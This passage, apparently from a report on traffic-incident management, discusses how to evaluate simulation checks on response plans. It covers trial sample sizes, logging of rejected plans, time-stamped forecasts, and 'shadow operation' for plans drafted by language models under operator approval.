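incidents in each group. At San Diego's rate of 335 planning events in 107 days, collecting 3,140 would take almost three years. It would take far longer if operators carried out as few plans as they did there, because a check can't change the outcome much when almost nothing goes ahead either way.

A smaller trial, like the one proposed for the Mill Road display, could use recorded incidents and plans with known faults. If operators accept 40% of the faulty plans when they see no simulation result and 20% when they see one, about 80 faulty plans in each group would be enough to detect the difference, provided the decisions are independent. The trial would test operators' judgement but not the effect on traffic.

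The control room also needs to log rejected plans, with the score, the operator's reason and what the traffic did afterwards. The log alone can't show whether a rejected plan would have worked, because nobody tried it. The control room could carry out a random half of the low-risk plans that score just below the threshold, such as slightly longer greens. If incidents where the plan was carried out turn out better than those where it wasn't, the threshold is too strict.

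The computer should also store each forecast with a time stamp before the outcome is known, so that nobody can adjust the model afterwards to fit. Operators can check a forecast of the queue with the plan only if the plan goes ahead as simulated, and the baseline forecast, which assumes no plan, only if nothing changes. In San Diego, the agencies did nothing in hundreds of events, which could all test the baseline forecast, but very few events could test the forecast for a plan. If the simulator gives a range that should contain the real queue 95% of the time, but the queue falls outside it in 20 of 100 incidents, the operator should also place less trust in the simulated difference between two plans.

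There appears to be no published trial of this kind for plans drafted by a language model. The only live pilot in Li and colleagues' survey didn't simulate its plans before approval. The survey describes a control room that would simulate a model's plans, but this has only been proposed. Li and colleagues recommend several stages of testing, including "shadow operation", in which the system runs on live traffic but can't control any equipment. San Diego did something similar in May and June 2013, when operators approved commands that the system never sent to the road. A control room could use a period of shadow operation to collect baseline forecasts and record which plans operators reject, without any risk to drivers.
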